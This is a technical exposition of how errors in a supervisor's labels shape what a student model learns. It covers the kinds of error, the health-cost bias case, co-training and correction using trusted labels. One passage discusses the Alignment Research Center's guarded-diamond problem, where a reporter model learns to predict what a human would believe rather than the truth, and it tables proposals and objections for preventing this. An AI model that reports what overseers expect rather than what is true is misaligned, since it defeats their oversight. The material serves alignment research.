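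Nalewaik, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, found this kind of error in US economic statistics. The first official estimate of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) comes out about a month after the quarter ends, when data for many components are still missing. These early estimates vary less than the revised ones, which classical error cannot explain. Nalewaik also regressed both sets of growth estimates on recent changes in stock prices, which may contain information the statisticians lacked. The coefficients for the early estimates added up to about two-thirds of the total for the revised estimates.

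The revised GDP coefficients were about two-thirds as large as those for gross domestic income, which measures the same output by adding up incomes. This second comparison is harder to interpret, because gross domestic income includes corporate profits, which affect stock prices directly. But when Nalewaik excluded profits, the coefficients rose further. This suggests that the income figures contain information about output that the GDP figures lack.

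Best-guess labels also make a student look more accurate than it is. The student that learned slopes of (1, 0) has zero error on held-out labels, but its average squared error against the truth is 1. Nalewaik warns about the same effect in regressions, where standard errors computed from such data give a misleading sense of precision about the truth.

All of this assumes that the supervisor uses its evidence well. Nalewaik notes that if a record-keeper misuses information, the estimates are generally biased, in a direction that depends on the misuse. If the supervisor in our example sees X1 but reports 1.3 · X1, a student that sees X1 learns a coefficient of 1.3. Converting labels into yes-or-no verdicts does as much harm here as it did to the bug counts. If a supervisor's best guess is 0.7 and the developer turns every probability above 0.5 into a yes, a student with the same evidence learns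 to predict 1. A developer with access to a supervisor's probabilities should therefore check whether they match the actual frequencies and, if they do, train on them directly.

A supervisor that reports its best guess can give different labels to cases with the same true outcome without biasing the student. In the example with independent inputs, a case with X1 = 2 and X2 = 0 gets a label of 2, and a case with X1 = 0 and X2 = 2 gets a label of 0, although the truth is 2 in both. The error is therefore differential for a student that sees only X1. That student is still unbiased because the supervisor's errors are mean-independent of X1, averaging zero at every value of it. If a supervisor labels cases with the same true outcome differently, the developer still has to ask whether it overreacts to an input or merely lacks other evidence.

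### Differential error

When a supervisor overreacts to an input, or makes more mistakes in some kinds of cases than in others, a student that can tell these cases apart learns to make the same errors, as the length-biased supervisor's student did. This can also happen without a judge, when a developer uses a convenient record in place of the outcome.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to find patients with complex health needs. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualify for a programme that gives them dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The developers wanted to predict health needs, but they trained the algorithm to predict total medical costs in the following year. Its inputs were insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications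 and detailed costs, but not race.

Cost is a plausible label for need, since sicker people need and receive more care on average. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients costs $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. This error is differential because the label depends on the patient's race even at the same level of need. Some of the gap arises because a count of illnesses is a crude measure of need that treats mild and severe illnesses alike. When Obermeyer and colleagues held the specific illnesses constant instead, the gap was still $1,144. They attribute it to barriers such as transport and competing demands from work, and to differences in how Black patients and the health system interact.

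The algorithm learned this error. Among patients at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

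Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this. The inputs still included past costs, and a patient who had trouble getting care last year is likely to have the same trouble this year. The error was therefore predictable from the inputs.

Checking the algorithm against its labels would not have revealed the problem. At the median score, Black patients later incurred costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and costs were also similar at the top of the score range. The algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because it treated both groups about equally in predicting cost.

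To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
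| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ only moderately in how well they find expensive or sick patients, but the share of Black patients almost doubles from the first model to the last. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Replacing the cost label with an index that combines health and cost then reduced the bias by 84%, with the same inputs and training process.

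Guerdan and colleagues later found another differential error in the same label. They treated both need and cost as yes-or-no variables and compared patients inside and outside the care programme. Among patients without high need, the cost label wrongly indicated high need for 64% of those in the programme and 37% of those outside it. Among patients with high need, the label missed 13% of those in the programme and 39% of those outside it. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that patients in the programme receive closer supervision, which raises their costs at any level of need.

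These rates differ enough to reverse the order of patients completely. The misclassification formula gives a 64% chance of a high-need label for a patient in the programme who certainly does not have high need, and a 61% chance for a patient outside it who certainly does. A student that could identify programme members would therefore rank the patient without high need first.

### One-sided error

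Some supervisors err in only one direction, so their errors do not average to zero. A reviewer may overlook bugs but never report one that isn't there, and people may leave embarrassing facts out of a survey but seldom make them up. If the average error is the same at every value of the inputs, the student's predictions are all off by that amount, but the differences between them are correct.

When errors are more spread out in long programs than in short ones, symmetric errors still average to zero, but the average of one-sided errors moves further from zero. For example, suppose the number of missed bugs follows the upper half of a normal distribution centered at zero, whose average is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the full distribution. If that standard deviation is 1 for short programs and 2 for long ones, the reviewer misses 0.8 bugs on average in short programs and 1.6 in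 long ones, so the student underestimates the difference in bugs between long and short programs by 0.8.

Millimet and Parmeter (2019), in *Accounting for Skewed or One-Sided Measurement Error in the Dependent Variable*, find that even fairly small skewed errors can bias a regression, particularly when the spread of the errors varies from case to case. A developer with a one-sided supervisor should therefore check where it misses most, even if its mistakes look like carelessness.

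### Classifying a real supervisor

Most supervisors make several kinds of error at once, and the student learns the sum of their averages. The combination can be worse than the separate errors suggest. Mean-reverting error, for example, doesn't change the ranking by itself, but it makes a bias towards length count for more. Suppose the length-biased supervisor also avoids extreme marks, so that it records only 0.6 of each difference in true quality but still adds half a point per standard deviation of length. The student's slopes on accuracy and length are then 0.6 and 0.5, so one standard deviation of accuracy outweighs up to 1.2 standard deviations of length, instead of two.

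Misjudging the type of error can also do harm. The published version of *Misclassification in binary choice models* (Meyer and Mittag, 2017) compares several ways of estimating a model from faulty yes-or-no outcomes. Wrongly restricting how the errors could relate to the regressors increased the bias of every estimator it tested. A developer who is unsure whether an error is differential should therefore not correct for it as if it were non-differential.

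The table shows how each kind of supervisor error affects a student trained to predict the average label. In every row, more data reduces the random variation in what the student learns, so the last column describes the fault that remains.

| Kind of error | Typical supervisor | What the student gets wrong | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Erratic but fair | Nothing on average, though its estimates are less precise | Yes |
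| Mean-reverting | Avoids extreme marks | The size of all effects, by the same factor; the ranking is right | No |
| Best guess, student sees only evidence that the supervisor used well | Careful but partly informed | Nothing on average, though it looks more accurate than it is | Yes |
| Best guess, student sees more than the supervisor | Careful but partly informed | The effects of inputs the supervisor lacked, and of inputs correlated with them | No |
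| Yes-or-no, with fixed error rates | Mislabels a fixed share of each class | Probabilities and cutoffs; the ranking is right if the error rates add up to less than 1 | No |
| Differential, with an average that varies with the inputs | Favours or neglects some kinds of case | Relative weights and often the ranking | No |
| One-sided, with the same average everywhere | Overlooks equally many faults in all kinds of case | The level of its predictions | No |
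| One-sided, with a spread that varies with the inputs | Overlooks more in some kinds of case | The level, and usually the relative weights | No |

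## Choosing student inputs that the supervisor's errors do not depend on

Whether an error is differential depends on the student as well as on the supervisor. If a supervisor is biased towards long answers, the student will learn that bias if its inputs reveal length, and not otherwise. A developer who cannot improve the supervisor can therefore still limit the effect of its errors by choosing the student's inputs.

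### How the inputs relate to the supervisor's cues

A cue is a piece of evidence that the supervisor reacts to when labelling. A failed test and a confident comment can both be cues, although only the failed test is good evidence of a bug. The cues determine the label, apart from random lapses, so the student can predict the supervisor's errors only to the extent that its inputs contain information about the cues.

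If the student inputs contain the cues, the student can reproduce the labels exactly, mistakes included. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a rule that labels a review as positive if it contains the word "incredible" and as negative if it contains "horrible". A student that counts words can fit these labels perfectly by giving those two words large weights and ignoring the rest. It repeats every mistake the rule makes and learns nothing about reviews that contain neither word. Copying is harmless only if the supervisor weighs its cues correctly, as it does when it reports its best guess. Even then, the student makes no use of any further evidence it has.

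If the inputs are independent of the cues given the truth, cases with the same true outcome get the same average label whatever their inputs, so the error is non-differential. With yes-or-no labels, the misclassification formula then applies, so the student's probabilities are compressed but remain in the right order as long as the supervisor does better than chance.

If the inputs are correlated with the cues even among cases with the same true outcome, the error is differential. The student then learns whatever part of the supervisor's errors its inputs predict, which may be a small part or nearly all of them.

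### A yes-or-no example

Half of a firm's programs have a security flaw. A reviewer labels them using only the result of an automated scan, which is right 80% of the time. The student can use a log of what each program did when it ran, which is right 90% of the time. Among flawed programs, the scan is wrong equally often whether the log is right or wrong, and the same is true among sound programs.

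The label always agrees with the scan, so a student given both the scan and the log learns to repeat the scan and is right 80% of the time.

A student that sees only the log has to average over the reviewer's mistakes. When the log indicates a flaw, the share of programs that the reviewer labels as flawed is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

When the log indicates no flaw, the share is 0.26. With a cutoff of 0.5, the student always gives the log's answer, so the student is right 90% of the time. Nobody could do better even with both pieces of evidence and perfect labels, because the log is more reliable and its answer is the better one to follow whenever the two disagree. In the terms of weak-to-strong experiments, PGR is 0 for the student with the scan and 1 for the student without it.

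A developer who tested the two students on fresh labels from the same reviewer would prefer the worse one, because the student that copies the scan matches all of these labels and the more accurate student matches only 74%.

Withholding the scan helps here because the student's other evidence is better than the reviewer's. If the log were right only 70% of the time, a student without the scan would be too, and copying the reviewer would be better.

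### Co-training

Machine-learning researchers used this kind of independence long before weak-to-strong experiments. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, consider cases that have two views, meaning two separate sets of inputs that describe the same case. Their example is a web page. One view, x₁, is the text of the page, and the other, x₂, is the text of the links that point to it. They assume that either view alone would be enough to classify every page correctly, and that the views are conditionally independent given the correct label:

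P(x₁ | x₂) = P(x₁ | correct label)

and likewise with the views exchanged. Among course home pages, for instance, the wording of the links then gives no further information about the wording of the page.

Their theorem starts from a weak predictor that uses only x₁. The predictor must label cases positive reasonably often, and those cases must be truly positive noticeably more often than cases overall. If some algorithm can also learn the right rule for x₂ from labels with random mistakes, then under conditional independence, the weak predictor and a supply of unlabelled cases are enough to learn the classification to any desired accuracy.

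The proof treats the weak predictor as a supervisor for a student that sees only x₂. Let p be the share of cases that are truly positive, c the share that the predictor calls positive, and q the share of those calls that are right. The rate at which the predictor misses true positives is a1 = 1 − qc/p, and its rate of false positives is a0 = (1 − q)c / (1 − p). The predictor's answer depends only on x₁, and x₁ is independent of x₂ given the truth, so these two rates are the same at every value of x₂. To the student, the predictor's mistakes therefore look like random flips of the correct label, even if they follow a simple pattern in x₁. The rates add up to

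a0 + a1 = 1 − c(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

which is below 1 whenever q is greater than p. This is the condition under which the labels put cases in the right order.

Very poor labels can meet this condition. Suppose 20% of pages are course pages, and a rule flags 10% of all pages, half of them correctly. The rule then misses 75% of the course pages and wrongly flags about 6% of the others. A student trained on the links learns a probability of 0.25 for course pages and 0.06 for other pages. Both are below 0.5, so the developer has to lower the cutoff, but any cutoff between the two probabilities separates the pages perfectly.

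Blum and Mitchell tested a version in which two classifiers take turns as supervisor. They used 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four universities and started both classifiers on the same 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the four pages it was most confident about, and both then trained on the enlarged set. The table shows the average error rates over five random splits of the data. A classifier that always answered no would have an error rate of 22%.

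| Classifier | Trained on 12 labelled pages | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the page | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Text of the links | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

This is a single task, and Blum and Mitchell say that further experiments are needed to establish what produced the pattern. They also doubt that conditional independence holds exactly, because it would mean that unlabelled pages and one slight hint were enough to work out the whole classification. The assumption seems plausible at first because a page and the links to it usually have different authors.

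Lang and colleagues restate the co-training result for a weak supervisor that uses one view and a student that uses the other. If the supervisor mislabels a share α of each class, and the student disagrees with the labels in a share d of cases, the student's true error rate is at most

(d − α) / (1 − 2α)

In the example with the scan, α is 0.2 and d is 0.26, which gives the correct error rate of 10%.

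The formula also gives a simple check that can reveal when a student is predicting the supervisor's mistakes. An error rate cannot be negative, so a student whose inputs are independent of the cues given the truth must disagree with fresh labels at least as often as the supervisor is wrong. If the supervisor is 80% accurate and the student matches 85% of its fresh labels, the student must be predicting some of the supervisor's mistakes. A 75% match rate would not rule this out, because the student could be copying some mistakes and making others of its own.

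The student can improve on its supervisor even when the views are not perfectly independent. A student without the cue must give the same answer to cases that look alike to it, so copying one of the supervisor's mistakes would mean contradicting the correct labels on similar-looking cases. Lang and colleagues show that this argument still holds with dependent views, provided that the mislabelled cases have enough correctly labelled neighbours.

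### Deleting the cue from a text

Some supervisors are simple enough that a developer knows the cue exactly. In seed matching, a user lists a few words for each topic, and a program labels each document by the listed words it contains. Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, trained classifiers on such labels and used each classifier's confidence to decide which half of the labels to keep for further training. On a collection of newsgroup posts, training on all the labels gave an accuracy of 80.1%, while training on only the correct ones would have given 90.6%.

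Confidence was a poor indicator of which labels were right, because the classifier was confident about any document that contained a listed word. To test whether the number of mistakes caused this, Dong and colleagues made a second set of labels in which each pair of topics had the same error rate as before, but the mistakes were placed at random. A classifier trained on these labels was confident mainly where the labels were right. The problem was therefore that the classifier's input included the words that had caused the mistakes.

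They then deleted the listed words from the training texts and left the labels as they were, which made confidence informative again. On newspaper articles sorted into 26 topics, where about 32% of the labels were wrong, the final classifier scored about 20% higher on one measure of accuracy and about 40% higher on another than the same method did on the original texts.

If the developer does not know the listed words, deleting words at random can also work. Suppose a document has n_s listed words and n_c other words that indicate its true topic, and the developer deletes each word with probability p. The chance that every listed word disappears and at least one useful word survives is

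p^(n_s) · (1 − p^(n_c))

A typical short news item in one of the datasets has one listed word and 27 useful ones. The best probability p of deleting each word is then about 0.88, which gives about an 85% chance of removing the listed word while keeping at least one useful word. Random deletion often did even better than deleting the listed words. Random deletion works because the cue is a small part of the text and the evidence about the topic is spread over many words. It would fail if the supervisor reacted to something present throughout the text, such as its tone.

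### Withholding an input or holding it fixed

In the example with accuracy and length, true quality is accuracy plus noise, and the supervisor adds half the standardized length. Accuracy and length were uncorrelated there, so a student without length would learn the correct slope of 1 on accuracy. Now suppose that accurate answers tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.4. At an accuracy of a, the average length is 0.4a, so the average label is

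a + 0.5 × 0.4a = 1.2a

A student that sees only accuracy learns a slope of 1.2, because accuracy now stands in for some of the missing length.

Removing length from the student's inputs still reduces its error, measured as the mean squared distance between its prediction and the average true quality of answers with that accuracy and length. A student given both inputs is off by 0.5 times the length, a mean squared distance of 0.25. A student given only accuracy is off by 0.2 times the accuracy, which lowers the mean squared distance to 0.04.

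The developer can instead train the student with length as an input, then set length to its average for every answer when using the student. During training, the student's coefficient on length captures the supervisor's bias, and the student learns the correct slope of 1 on accuracy. With length fixed at its average, the bias no longer affects any prediction, and the distance is 0.

In practice, a cue usually carries some information about true quality. If length really improves an answer, with a slope of 0.3, the labels have a slope of 0.8 on length, and both remedies discard useful information.

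| What the developer does with length | Length has no true effect | Length has a true slope of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Withholds it | 0.04 | 0.116 |
| Trains with it, then holds it at its average | 0 | 0.09 |

These numbers follow a simple pattern. Let t be the true slope on length, b the supervisor's bias, and R² the share of the variance in length that the remaining inputs can predict, which is 0.4² = 0.16 here. If the supervisor has no other bias, the distances are

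- b² for keeping length,
- b²R² + t²(1 − R²) for withholding it, and
- t² for holding it fixed.

The distance for withholding length is a weighted average of the other two distances, so it lies between them. If the bias is larger than the true effect, holding length fixed is the best option and keeping it as an input is the worst. If the true effect is larger, the order is reversed. The correlation between length and the other inputs affects how close withholding comes to each alternative, but not the order.

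Holding an input fixed requires more of the labels than withholding it does, because they must contain information about the truth beyond what that input provides. The length-biased supervisor's labels meet this requirement, since that supervisor judges quality and then adds something for length. The reviewer who relies on the scan knows nothing else about the program, so a student that sees the scan gives the log no weight. Holding the scan fixed would make that student give every program the same answer, so the only remedy that works in this case is to withhold the scan.

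The developer also needs a separate input to hold fixed. A language model that reads an answer can detect its length from the text, and the developer can't set that length to the average without rewriting the answer. If the student receives only a noisy measure of length, it still attributes part of the bias to accuracy. A flexible student may also have learned that accuracy matters more in long answers than in short ones, and then its predictions at average length are wrong for both.

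### How much truth an input must contain

A developer who cannot hold an input fixed has to decide whether to include it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider a student whose prediction is linear in the input. They prove that leaving the input out lowers the student's squared error against the truth if, among cases with the same values of the other inputs, the input is related to the label in one direction and to the truth in the opposite direction.

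Their simulated crime data show how such a reversal can happen. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one from a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because police there make more arrests for the same behaviour. That person is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood itself has little influence on behaviour, a student trained on arrests learns the wrong sign for neighbourhood.

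This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. If s is the slope that the student learns on the input and t is the true slope, both with the other inputs held constant, then including the input changes the average squared error by

s(s − 2t) · (variance of the input that the other inputs cannot predict)

Including the input therefore helps only if t is more than half of s. In the example where length has a true slope of 0.3, the student learns a slope of 0.8. The theorem does not apply because the effects have the same sign. But 0.3 is less than half of 0.8, so withholding length reduces the distance, from 0.25 to 0.116. The rule is convenient because the developer can observe s in the labels and needs only a rough idea of t.

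Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried leaving inputs out in the health-care case, using released data that imitate the original patient records. They trained two models to predict cost, the faulty label. One used 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic data, and the other used only the 128 that describe current health. They checked which patients had at least three chronic illnesses in the following year. Whatever the size of the care programme, the model with fewer inputs found more of these patients and selected more Black patients, without requiring any new labels.

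### Two signs of the truth or two parts of it

Withholding the scan worked because the scan and the log are two signs of the same fact. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which one model identifies a car's brand from its design and another from its logo. The design model's mistakes are almost independent of the logo, so they act as random noise for a student that uses the logo.

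The method fails if the supervisor and the student see different parts of the truth instead. Suppose a program is acceptable only if it is both correct and secure. Half of all programs are correct and, independently, half are secure. The reviewer can judge only correctness and approves every correct program, so the reviewer is right about 75% of programs and wrong only about those that are correct but insecure. The developer, remembering the scan, withholds all evidence about correctness and gives the student perfect information about security. But the reviewer approves half of the secure programs and half of the insecure ones, so the student learns to predict 0.5 for every program, acceptable or not.

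The supervisor here is nearly as accurate as the one with the scan, and the student has perfect evidence about its part of the truth. But given the truth, the supervisor's errors now depend on the student's input. Among unacceptable programs, the reviewer approves half of the insecure ones but none of the secure ones. This difference exactly cancels the advantage secure programs should have.

The same thing happens in the earlier example where the truth is X1 + X2 and the supervisor sees only X1. A student that sees both has an average squared error of 1. If X1 is withheld, the student sees only X2, and the labels contain no information about X2. The student then predicts the same value for every case, and its average squared error rises to 2.

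A developer can tell the two situations apart by asking whether the supervisor's evidence and the student's evidence could disagree even if both were accurate. If the scan and the log disagree about a flaw, one of them must be wrong. But a program can be correct and insecure, so accurate evidence about its correctness can disagree with accurate evidence about its security. Blum and Mitchell rule out this kind of disagreement by assuming that each view alone is enough to classify an example correctly.

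If the two parts are correlated, the student can learn to value the part the supervisor can't judge, but only as a sign of the part the supervisor can. For example, when careful programmers write code that is both correct and secure, a reviewer who judges only correctness still approves more of the secure programs, and the student learns to value security as a sign of correctness. It cannot learn from these approvals how much security matters in itself. For that, the developer needs a supervisor who can judge security.

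### When the student can work out the cue

A student may still be able to infer a removed cue from its remaining inputs, just as a language model can often guess a deleted word from the words around it. In the formula for withholding, as the remaining inputs predict the cue better, R² approaches 1 and the distance approaches b², its value when the cue is kept. A more capable student can infer more from the same inputs, so a restriction that works for a small model may not work for a large one.

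Partial information about a cue can even do more harm than the cue itself. Suppose the student in the scan example sees the log and also a trace of the scan, such as a file that matches the scan's result 75% of the time, whatever the truth. The log matches the reviewer's labels 74% of the time. The trace predicts the labels slightly better, so the student follows it whenever the two disagree. But the trace is right about the flaw in only

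0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

or 65% of programs. The student would have been right 90% of the time without the trace, and 80% of the time with the scan itself.

This problem is most severe in the guarded diamond example, where the reporter's input is the state of an AI that can predict the video the labelers react to. Many entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed ways to keep the reporter from working out what a person saw. Most of the center's objections describe ways a reporter could still predict a person's beliefs, but one is that the restriction could keep an honest reporter from finding the facts it needs.

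| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Penalize the reporter if another model can reconstruct the video from the parts of the state that the reporter uses | The parts needed to predict a person's belief may carry a lower penalty than the parts needed to find the truth |
| Let the reporter use only a small, fixed part of the state for each question | The AI may not store a given kind of fact in a predictable place, so an honest reporter could not find it either |
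| Give many reporters random parts of the state, in the hope that some will be honest | If predicting beliefs takes much less information, almost any part that allows an honest answer also allows a simulated one |
| Compress the state so that nobody can recover the video from it | The compressor can simulate the person itself and store only the resulting beliefs |
| Hide random parts of the input | The reporter can guess what is missing and give the answer a person would probably give |

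The centre looks for methods that survive every counterexample it can think of, so these objections show only that the proposals offer no guarantee, not that they usually fail. The centre concedes that compression seems to make a dishonest reporter's job harder, and it is unsure whether the compressor in its counterexample is computationally feasible. A developer with a less demanding goal might benefit from such a restriction, but would have to check on real cases that the student has not learned a way around it.

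### Judging each candidate input

A developer cannot work out which inputs to withhold from the supervisors' labels alone. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors and labels, which differ only in the unknown truth. In one, preventing the student from using one of a supervisor's cues raises its squared error from 3.25, the error of a student that copies the supervisor, to 4.25. In the other, the same restriction lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. The developer cannot determine which situation applies from any amount of unlabelled data, so the following procedure relies on knowledge of how the supervisor works or on a small set of trusted labels.

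1. List the cues. These include everything the supervisor can see when labelling, and anything else that might sway its judgement.
2. For each candidate input, ask whether the supervisor would treat two cases differently because of it if their true outcomes were the same. If not, and if the input does not help to predict a cue among such cases, keep it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when the supervisor's errors are independent of all the inputs, an extra input never makes the student worse on average.
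3. If the supervisor does react to the input, compare the input's true effect with its effect on the labels, holding the other inputs constant. Keep the input if the true effect has the same sign and is more than half as large.
4. Otherwise, hold the input fixed after training if the student receives it separately and the labels contain other information about the truth. If not, withhold it.
5. Check what remains. The remaining inputs should be signs of the whole truth and not only of a part that the supervisor cannot see. Train a model to predict each withheld cue from them, among trusted cases with the same true outcome. If it succeeds, the student may be able to do the same.
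6. Repeat the comparison after each change, because an input's effect depends on which other inputs the student has.

Suppose the software firm's reviewer tires as programs get longer, counts two bugs too few when the comments sound confident, and subtracts two bugs from the count when the programmer is senior. Suppose also that senior programmers' programs really have one bug fewer than others of the same kind. The firm would then choose the student's inputs as follows.

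| Input | True effect on bugs | Effect on the reviewer's count | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, per hundred lines | +2 | +1.5 | Keep |
| Each late change | +1 | +1 | Keep |
| Confident comments | 0 | −2 | Hold fixed or withhold |
| Senior programmer | −1 | −3 | Hold fixed or withhold |

Length is worth keeping as an input to the student even though the reviewer's error depends on it, because the labels still contain most of its true effect. It is better to leave out the programmer's seniority, which is real evidence but which the reviewer exaggerates threefold.

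The firm may not know the true effects this precisely. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting true outcomes for a small subset of cases, even if there are too few to train on, and using them to compare different sets of inputs. If that is impossible, they recommend simulating true outcomes under a range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the decision changes. If a developer needs an input that fails the test and controls the labeller, they can instead retrain the labeller so that its errors no longer vary with that input, as Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025) do in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*.

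## Measuring the dependence with trusted labels and correcting for it

The rule for keeping an input compares its true effect with its effect on the labels. More labels from the same supervisor do not help with this comparison, because a real effect and a bias of the same size produce identical labels.

Comparing a supervisor with a second one measures only part of its error. Subtracting the second supervisor's labels from the first's removes the truth and leaves e₁ − e₂, the difference between the two errors. If the first supervisor adds 0.5 points per standard deviation of length and the second adds 0.2, a regression of this difference on length gives a slope of 0.3. Error slopes of 0.8 and 0.5 would give the same result, because any bias the two supervisors share cancels out. To measure the whole error, the developer needs a small set of cases with trusted labels, which are close enough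 to the true outcome to check the supervisor against.

### The error regression

Sanford and colleagues propose a simple test for researchers who use a machine-learning model's output as the outcome in a regression. It works for any supervisor:

1. Draw a random sample of the cases that the supervisor labels.
2. Obtain a trusted label for each, from someone who has not seen the supervisor's label.
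3. Subtract the trusted label from the supervisor's label to get the error.
4. Regress the errors on all the student inputs together.
5. Read each coefficient with its confidence interval. It estimates the bias in the corresponding coefficient of a linear student.
6. Train a flexible model to predict the errors from the inputs, and test it on trusted cases that it has not seen.

The sample given trusted labels has to represent the cases on which the student will train, so it can't simply be the cases that are easiest to check. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers an online platform that wants to measure the share of views that go to harmful content. If its labeller makes more mistakes on widely seen content, the error rates from a convenient test set are wrong for this purpose, and so is any correction based on them.

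Some developers have only a published accuracy figure or a test set without the student's inputs. They can learn the overall error rates from these, but not whether the errors vary with the inputs. Corrections for this situation exist, but they require further assumptions about the errors. For example, *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) develops one for labels used as regressors.

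A simple random sample is a poor way to study rare outcomes. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 784 contains fewer than one harmful output on average. The developer can instead sample suspicious cases more heavily, as long as every case has some chance of selection. Weighting each sampled case by the inverse of its selection probability then corrects for the oversampling.

The regression should include all the inputs because the rule for keeping an input requires holding the others constant. Since the learned slope is the true slope plus the error slope, an input meets the rule if the error slope divided by the learned slope is less than one half. For the software firm's reviewer, this ratio is −2/−3 = 0.67 for the programmer's seniority and −0.5/1.5 = −0.33 for length, which matches the firm's decision to leave out seniority and keep length.

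### How many trusted labels the test needs

With one input and n trusted cases, the standard error of the error slope is approximately

SD(e) / (SD(X) · √n)

where SD(e) is the standard deviation of the errors around their regression line and SD(X) is that of the input. To have an 80% chance of finding a slope significant at the 5% level, the slope must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. The required number of trusted labels is therefore

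n = (2.80 · SD(e) / (error slope · SD(X)))²

If the errors and the input have the same spread, detecting a slope of 0.1 takes 784 trusted labels, and detecting a slope half that size takes four times as many.

| Error slope to detect | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 784 |
| 0.05 | 3,136 |

Detecting a large bias takes few trusted labels. If program lengths have a standard deviation of 200 lines, and the tired reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of two bugs among programs of the same length, then detecting the error slope of −0.5 bugs per hundred lines takes only 32 carefully checked programs. Correlation among the inputs raises this number. If the other inputs predict half of an input's variance, the test needs twice as many labels, because only the remaining half helps to isolate that input's slope.

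A nonsignificant result from a small sample is weak evidence that there is no bias. Sanford and colleagues recommend calculating the smallest bias that the sample could reliably detect. With 200 trusted labels and equal spreads, this is about 0.2. The confidence interval gives similar information after the test. With 784 labels, an estimated slope of 0.02 has an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so the developer can rule out a bias of 0.2 but not one of 0.05. It helps to decide in advance how large a bias would matter.

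### Errors that a straight line misses

The supervisor who overrates very short and very long answers can have an error slope of zero, yet a flexible student will learn the error. In the last step of the procedure, the developer looks for such patterns by comparing the flexible model's squared error on unseen trusted cases with the squared error from always predicting the average supervisor error. Apart from sampling noise, the improvement is a lower bound on how much of the error's variance the inputs can predict. For example, if the squared error falls from 1 to 0.9, at least a tenth of the variance is predictable.

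A lack of improvement is weaker evidence, because a student trained on a million labels can learn patterns that a model trained on 800 trusted cases cannot find. The developer can partly get around this problem by using the trained student's predictions. Among trusted cases for which the student predicts about 8, the average supervisor error estimates how much too high those predictions are. Each prediction summarizes what the student learned from the million labels in one number, so a few hundred trusted cases are enough for this check. But the check misses biases that cancel among cases with the same prediction, as when the student gives the same score to a good short answer and a worse long one.

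### A validation study of earnings

Economists have used the error regression on survey answers for decades. Bound and colleagues treated the detailed payroll records of a large manufacturing company as the truth. In 1983, interviewers asked 418 of its workers about their 1982 earnings. In 1987, they asked 341 of the same workers and 151 new ones about their 1986 earnings.

The errors in the survey answers were mean-reverting. Bound and colleagues used the regression of errors on true earnings to calculate that a study using the survey answers could understate the effects of other variables on earnings by 10 to 17%. Bound and Krueger (1989), in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, also found mean-reverting errors when they compared a national survey with Social Security payroll records for 2,924 men and 465 women.

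The 10 to 17% figure assumes that the errors depend on the regressors only through true earnings. Bound and colleagues checked this by regressing the logarithm of earnings on education, years with the company (tenure) and earlier work experience, once using earnings from the survey and once using earnings from the records. The coefficients are approximately the proportional change in earnings per year of education or tenure. The table shows the two coefficients that differed clearly between the regressions.

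| Coefficient | Year of earnings | From interviews | From records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1986 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| Tenure | 1982 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

The interviews overstated the return to education by about a third, because in 1986 workers with more education had more positive errors. Mean reversion alone would have made the interviews understate it. A developer should therefore regress the supervisor's errors on the student inputs as well as on the true outcome, because the regression on the inputs can show a bias in the opposite direction.

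The errors also followed different patterns in the two years, with a clear slope on education in 1986 and on tenure in 1982. Bound and colleagues traced most of the discrepancy to unemployment. Many of the company's workers were unemployed for part of 1982, but none were in 1986. Those with long spells of unemployment tended to overreport their earnings, perhaps because they gave their usual annual pay. Unemployment was more common among workers with short tenure, so the slope of the error on tenure was negative.

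Bound and colleagues then added 1982 unemployment to the error regression. The slope on tenure shrank from about −0.003 to −0.0016, within two standard errors of zero, and the results resembled those for 1986. The regression accounted for 13.8% of the error variance, up from 5.4%.

The error slope on tenure arose because tenure was correlated with unemployment in one particular year. Tenure itself may have had little to do with how people reported their earnings. A supervisor's error slopes can also depend on the mix of cases. If the reviewer undercounts bugs in programs with confident comments, and senior programmers start to write such comments more often, the error slope on seniority will change even though the reviewer has not. A developer should therefore repeat the error regression whenever the cases or the supervisor change, and look for the cue that produces each slope.

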